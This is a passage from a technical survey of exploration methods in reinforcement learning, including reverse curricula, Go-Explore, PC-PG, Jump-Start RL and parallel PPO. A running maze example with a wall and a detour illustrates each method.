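Other experiments suggest that good experience isn't always enough. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the controller gives written instructions every eight steps to a lower-level policy already trained to follow them. A flat agent with the same data, including expert actions to copy, learned the simpler tasks but not the harder ones. This differs from Nachum and colleagues' result with the shadow agent, possibly because the hierarchical agent started with a trained lower level, while the flat agent had to learn everything in one policy.

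*Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) separated exploring from learning inside a hierarchical agent. The method builds a graph of the places the agent has visited and, in some episodes, sends the agent to the edge of the explored area. It also trains both levels of the agent to imitate good routes pieced together from different episodes. In an S-shaped ant maze, removing this imitation barely changed how much of the maze the agent covered, but its success rate fell considerably. Flat SAC learned almost nothing in these mazes, but it had neither the graph nor the imitation. All the agents were also off-policy, unlike PPO.

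For the agent at the wall, the two explanations overlap. The controller has to keep trying the opening, and the lower level has to become reliable enough for those attempts to succeed. Rewarding an option for its own part of the route helps with both. In HIRO, the lower level is also rewarded for getting closer to its target, so much of what Nachum and colleagues count as better exploration involves subgoal rewards. HIRO also describes those targets by position, a design choice that builds in the knowledge that location matters.

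Switching Ensemble is the main evidence that subgoal rewards aren't always necessary. HiPPO, which has a hierarchy but no subgoal rewards, failed in the G-maze, and this is the main evidence that such a hierarchy may not be enough for PPO. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different algorithms and different mazes. The closest PPO equivalent of the shadow experiment would be to start some of a flat agent's episodes from places that SOL had reached in the G-maze. If the flat agent then learned the route, its main problem would have been reaching those places.

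## Does it help to choose where episodes begin?

If an episode of the two-route example begins at the last junction of the detour, one right choice leads to the goal. An untrained agent then succeeds half the time, compared with one time in 32 from the detour's entrance. The wall is no longer an option. A right choice returns +1 and a wrong one −8, so the policy gradient favours the right choice from the first batch.

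Once the agent gets that choice right 97% of the time, episodes can begin one junction earlier, where it succeeds about 49% of the time. After five such stages, the agent has learned the detour before ever having to choose it, and starting from the entrance returns −0.27 on average, compared with −1 for the wall. A detour with 20 choices would take 20 stages and need nearly 99% accuracy at each choice, but the agent would succeed in at least 40% of its episodes at the start of every stage.

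The order of the starting points matters. If the agent trains in front of the wall first, it may start the detour in only one episode in a thousand by the end of that phase. Training from points farther along the detour then teaches it to finish the route, which makes starting the detour the better choice, but the agent still rarely does so.

### Working backwards from the goal

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to "learning from easy missions", a method by Asada and colleagues that starts episodes near the goal and gradually moves the start away. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starts:

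1. The list of starts begins with a single state in which the agent has reached the goal.
2. From states on the list, the program takes random actions for up to 50 steps at a time and records the states it passes through. It picks 200 of these as new starts and adds 100 old ones.
3. The agent trains for five updates on episodes that begin at these starts.
4. The program keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and repeats from step 2.

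Random actions can't carry the agent through a wall, so in the running example the starts spread from the goal to the opening and back along the detour, without a map. The 90% limit also suits this example, because the agent keeps practising from the entrance until it completes 90% of its detours, which is above the 78% at which the detour becomes worthwhile.

Other ways of choosing nearby starts can lose this property. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that picks points between a sampled state and the goal, then adjusts them to satisfy the task's constraints. On a straight line from the agent to the goal, starts beyond the wall would be easy, but all the others would require the whole detour, so there would be no starts of intermediate difficulty.

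Florensa and colleagues tested reverse curricula on a point in a G-shaped maze, a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, and a robot arm putting a ring on a peg or turning a key in a lock. They used Trust Region Policy Optimization, PPO's predecessor, with a reward only at the goal and five runs per method. The comparison agent also started from varied positions, spread evenly over the whole area around the goal. It succeeded in about 10% of episodes on the ring task and 2% on the key task, almost all from starts right next to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts, so varying the starts was not enough by itself.

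The comparison agent's failures in the G-shaped maze are a clear case of premature exploitation. Its first batch sometimes contained only a few successes, all approaching the goal from one side. The update then made the agent move in that direction wherever it was, and some runs never learned to approach from the other side.

A bad reward can still do harm when you change where episodes begin. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance penalty, performance changed little on the ring task but fell considerably on the key task, because the penalty led the agent to a local optimum.

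The starts also spread in every direction, which wastes training if the real start is far away in just one direction. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that a biased set of starts can slow the expansion or make the policy overfit. To address this, they train several agents at once and periodically swap the agents' critics.

### Going back before exploring

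When nobody can supply a goal state, the agent has to work forwards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute much of the difficulty to two problems. One is *detachment*, in which the algorithm loses track of places worth exploring from. For example, an agent with a novelty reward might explore half the detour, use up the bonus there, and switch to another corridor. By the time it has finished exploring that corridor, its policy may no longer lead back to the unexplored half of the detour.

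*Derailment* occurs when exploratory actions keep the agent from returning to a place it has already reached. If an agent knows the first 19 choices of a 20-choice detour but random exploration makes it choose wrongly one time in ten, it reaches the last junction only 14% of the time.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It groups similar states into *cells*, such as all positions in one square of a grid:

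1. The algorithm picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the simulator to the saved state, so the agent returns without any chance of going astray.
3. The agent explores from there with random actions. In Atari games it takes 100 steps and repeats its previous action 95% of the time.
4. The algorithm adds any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell by a better route, the new route replaces the old one.

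*Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting one room of a house, then the rooms next to it, and so on.

If the algorithm always returned to the farthest correct junction, each new choice would take two attempts on average. It would find the five-choice detour in about 10 attempts and a 20-choice one in about 40. It needs more in practice because it can't identify which junctions lie on the right route. The return of −8 for a failed detour doesn't hinder the search at this stage, because the algorithm compares a route only with other routes to the same cell.

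This search produces a list of actions, not a policy, and the list may fail if anything varies. A second phase therefore trains a policy from the best routes using the "backward algorithm", which starts episodes near the end of a recorded route and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On *Pitfall!*, they averaged 6,954, while earlier methods tested under the same conditions scored no points. Including the character's room and position in the cells raised these scores to about 1.7 million and 102,571. The choice of what to store therefore matters as much here as it does in novelty search.

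A simulated robot arm provides a more controlled comparison. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with no reward until it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based novelty reward also found none, although it trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's search. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials. The novelty agent and Go-Explore divided the states into the same cells, so the difference probably came from Go-Explore storing places and returning to them.

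Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a policy trained with PPO to return to a chosen cell, instead of restoring a saved state. The policy gets there by following the cells on the best known route. This version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*. Exploring with the trained policy also found more than four times as many cells as taking random actions.

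### Keeping the old policies

Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, store policies instead of states. Every episode begins at the same place, and the algorithm uses its earlier policies to reach other places:

1. The *policy cover*, a collection of policies, begins with one that acts at random.
2. The algorithm estimates which actions in which states the cover already tries often, and attaches a bonus to the rest.
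3. It picks a policy from the cover and runs it for a random number of steps. The new policy then takes over and learns from what follows, with the task reward and the bonus added together.
4. The trained policy joins the cover, and the cycle repeats.

If $d^i$ is the distribution of states and actions that policy $i$ visits, the new policy trains from the average over all the policies so far:

$$\rho^n_{\text{cov}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} d^i(s,a)$$

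PC-PG addresses a weakness of ordinary novelty rewards in the two-route example, where the bonus can fade before the agent follows the detour reliably. PC-PG's bonus also disappears once the cover includes the detour, but the policy that went there stays in the cover and keeps bringing the agent to the detour's junctions, so the agent continues to practice there.

In the theoretical version, the bonus equals the largest return the task could give, which is 100 if the discount factor is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1. An unexplored action therefore looks at least as good as any action the agent knows.

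For problems with finitely many states and actions, the method finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is how far the policy may fall short of optimal. The method doesn't need a favourable start-state distribution, because the cover provides one. The guarantee extends to problems with a suitable linear structure but not to neural networks in general. The proof uses natural policy gradient.

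Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues ran their experiments with PPO and neural networks. The most relevant experiment has two chains, and nine of the ten actions at each link lead to a dead state. The right action carries a small penalty and the wrong ones carry none, so immediate rewards steer the agent towards a dead state, much as the distance reward steers it towards the wall. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. The table shows the share of 20 runs that succeeded.

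| Method | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links | 15 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with random network distillation | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The novelty reward got PPO past the early penalties, but the agent often showed detachment: it reached the end of one chain, became nearly deterministic and never explored the other. PC-PG kept policies for both chains in its cover.

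In a second task, a car must climb a hill for a reward of 100 and loses a little reward for using its engine. PPO learned to do nothing. PC-PG found a good policy in all five runs, while PPO with the novelty reward did so only in some. PC-PG also visited far more of a set of mazes than either alternative, but the mazes had no task reward, so this result doesn't show whether PC-PG can overcome a misleading one.

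### Letting a guide lead the way

If a policy that can follow part of the route already exists, it can take the agent to the point where the learning policy takes over. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) let such a *guide policy* control the first $h$ steps of each episode and the learning policy control the rest. At first $h$ covers nearly the whole route, and it shrinks each time the two policies' combined performance passes a threshold, until the learning policy acts alone.

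A guide can help even if it performs poorly. One that makes each choice on the detour correctly 70% of the time completes the detour in only 17% of its attempts, too few to outperform the route that ends at the wall. But it reaches the last junction in 24% of attempts, compared with 6% for random choices.

Uchendu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the method, the shortfall from the best return is at most of the order of

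$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{T^{1/2}}$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ is the amount of training data. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the guide visit a state. The guide must go where the best policy goes, but it may choose the wrong actions there.

They tested the method in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, using Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an off-policy algorithm that first learns from recorded data. Each score below is out of 100 and is the average of 20 runs.

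| Maze and recorded steps | IQL alone | Guide, shrinking $h$ | Guide, random $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Large, 100,000 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Large, 1 million | 62.4 | 62.9 | 48.6 |

The guide helped most when there was some data but not much. With only 1,000 recorded steps, both methods scored zero in these two mazes. On a grasping task with 20 demonstrations, a Q-learning method succeeded 0% of the time by itself and 91% with a guide trained to copy the demonstrations. Choosing $h$ at random gave 89%, so reaching useful states seems to have mattered more there than visiting them in a particular order.

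None of these tests used PPO. With PPO, the simplest approach would be to update the policy only on the steps it controlled, since the guide's steps come from a different policy.

A bad guide can harm learning. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which would delay the learner until the guide's share of the episode ends. A guide trained on the distance reward would be nearly as bad, because it would lead the learner to the wall.

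Demonstrations can also supply the starting states directly. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes Backplay, which resets the simulator to states along a demonstration and moves the starting point backwards over training. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) draws starting states from an expert's states but still aims for the best return from the ordinary start.

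### Restarting where the agent fails

Recent automatic curricula choose where episodes begin based on the agent's own performance. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) adjusts the starting points according to the agent's success rate on each part of a task, without using demonstrations. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) trains a card-game agent with PPO and begins half of the episodes at stored states, favouring situations in which the agent has been losing.

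The card-game paper also notes that PPO's probability ratio corrects for changes in the policy but not for changes in where episodes begin. The updates therefore no longer follow the gradient of the return from the ordinary start. The researchers always test on complete games. The distorted updates help in the two-route example, but some episodes must still begin in front of the wall, or the agent never learns to set out from there.

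*Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of a *Pac-Man* agent, found that moving a restart slightly could make the remaining task much easier, which made it hard to judge how difficult early stages were. The researchers therefore saved these restarts for the last stage of training. On the detour, moving the start past one junction doubles an untrained agent's success rate.

Restarts of this kind would do little to help an agent already stuck at the wall. Its recent failures all happen there, so the stored states would be there too.

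### What is possible on a physical robot?

A simulator can put the agent anywhere at once, but a physical robot has to walk or be carried.

| Method | What it needs | On a physical robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse curriculum | A goal state, resets to any start, moves that the agent can undo | Only if someone can place the robot at each start |
| Go-Explore with saved states | A simulator that can save and restore states | No |
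| Go-Explore with a return policy | An archive and a policy that can reach its cells | Possible in principle |
| PC-PG | A stored set of policies and the ordinary start | Possible in principle |
| Jump-Start | A guide policy and the ordinary start | Possible in principle |
| Demonstration states | An expert's recorded states and resets to them | Only if someone can recreate those states |

All the results above come from simulations or games. On a real robot, each failure of an unreliable return policy to reach the chosen place would waste time and might damage the robot. The easiest option for a small wheeled robot in a maze may well be to carry it to the last junction. The other common approach is to train in simulation, where resets are easy, and transfer the finished policy.

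*Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* describes reverse curricula as strictly requiring a deterministic simulator or known backward dynamics, which seems too strong. Florensa and colleagues find new starts by taking ordinary forward actions from old ones, so they need resets and reversible movement but no model of backward dynamics. Their method would fail on a route with a one-way drop, because random actions from below could never lead back up.

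### Do more parallel copies widen the search?

Modern simulators can run thousands of copies of a task at once. Suppose a million copies all start in front of the wall and the agent starts the detour in 0.1% of them. The batch then contains about 1,000 detours, and an untrained agent completes 31 of them. That is far better than no attempts, but the detours average −7.72, so the update still pushes the policy toward the wall.

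Changing where episodes begin gives the agent more practice at the detour's last choice with fewer copies. If 128 copies begin in equal numbers at the detour's five junctions, an untrained agent practises that choice about 50 times per round of episodes. If every episode began in front of the wall instead, an agent that sets out on the detour 1% of the time would need about 80,000 copies to get the same practice.

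Running more copies of the environment can fix a different kind of plateau. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that stop improving because each update is too large for the noisy data behind it. Their policies keep changing a lot without getting better, whereas an agent stuck at the wall hardly changes. When the researchers kept a stalled policy closer to its recent versions, it immediately started learning again.

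More copies help here because they reduce the noise and make the policy change less for each step of experience. On Kinetix, a large collection of physics puzzles, performance with the usual setup levelled off within 10 billion steps. With over a million copies, 512 times the usual number, PPO kept improving for a trillion steps. The copies mostly ran different puzzles, so adding more also added variety. Beukman and colleagues limit their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards and leave hard exploration for future work.

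It is less clear whether copies of a single task add variety. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Singla and colleagues in which PPO gained less and less from extra copies, because a single policy produces similar episodes. But part of that limit came from the settings. When Beukman and colleagues reran Singla's code with smaller portions of data per update, PPO made much better use of the extra copies.

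The timing of episode starts also matters. If every copy of the environment starts at the same moment and a batch covers 256 steps, the first batch contains nothing from the end of a 350-step route. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with simultaneous starts, adding copies beyond about 1,024 no longer sped up PPO training on a block-stacking task. On a humanoid robot task, training slowed sharply at 6,144 copies. When the copies started at different times, adding more kept shortening training.

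*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) provides evidence that parallel copies can widen exploration. With the total amount of data held fixed, more copies covered a broader range of states, and agents did better midway through training on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Phoenix*, two games where progress depends on rare events. Separate copies give more independent samples than a few long runs do, even under the same policy, but they don't make that policy any more likely to leave the wall.

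Copies of an agent can run different policies. In the method by Singla and colleagues, several "followers" explore while a "leader" learns from all their data. Shitanda and colleagues show that followers can stray too far from the leader for their data to be useful, because PPO has to reweight their actions by how likely the leader was to take them. Their method keeps each follower close to the leader but rewards it for being distinguishable from the others. This method beat both PPO and the earlier method on several robot tasks.

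If the leader sets out on the detour 1% of the time and one follower does so 50% of the time, the follower's decision to set out has a weight of only 0.02 in the leader's update. But PPO calculates the weight separately for each action, so if both policies behave alike beyond the opening, the follower's choices there have full weight. The leader can therefore learn the detour from the follower's episodes while still heading for the wall in its own.
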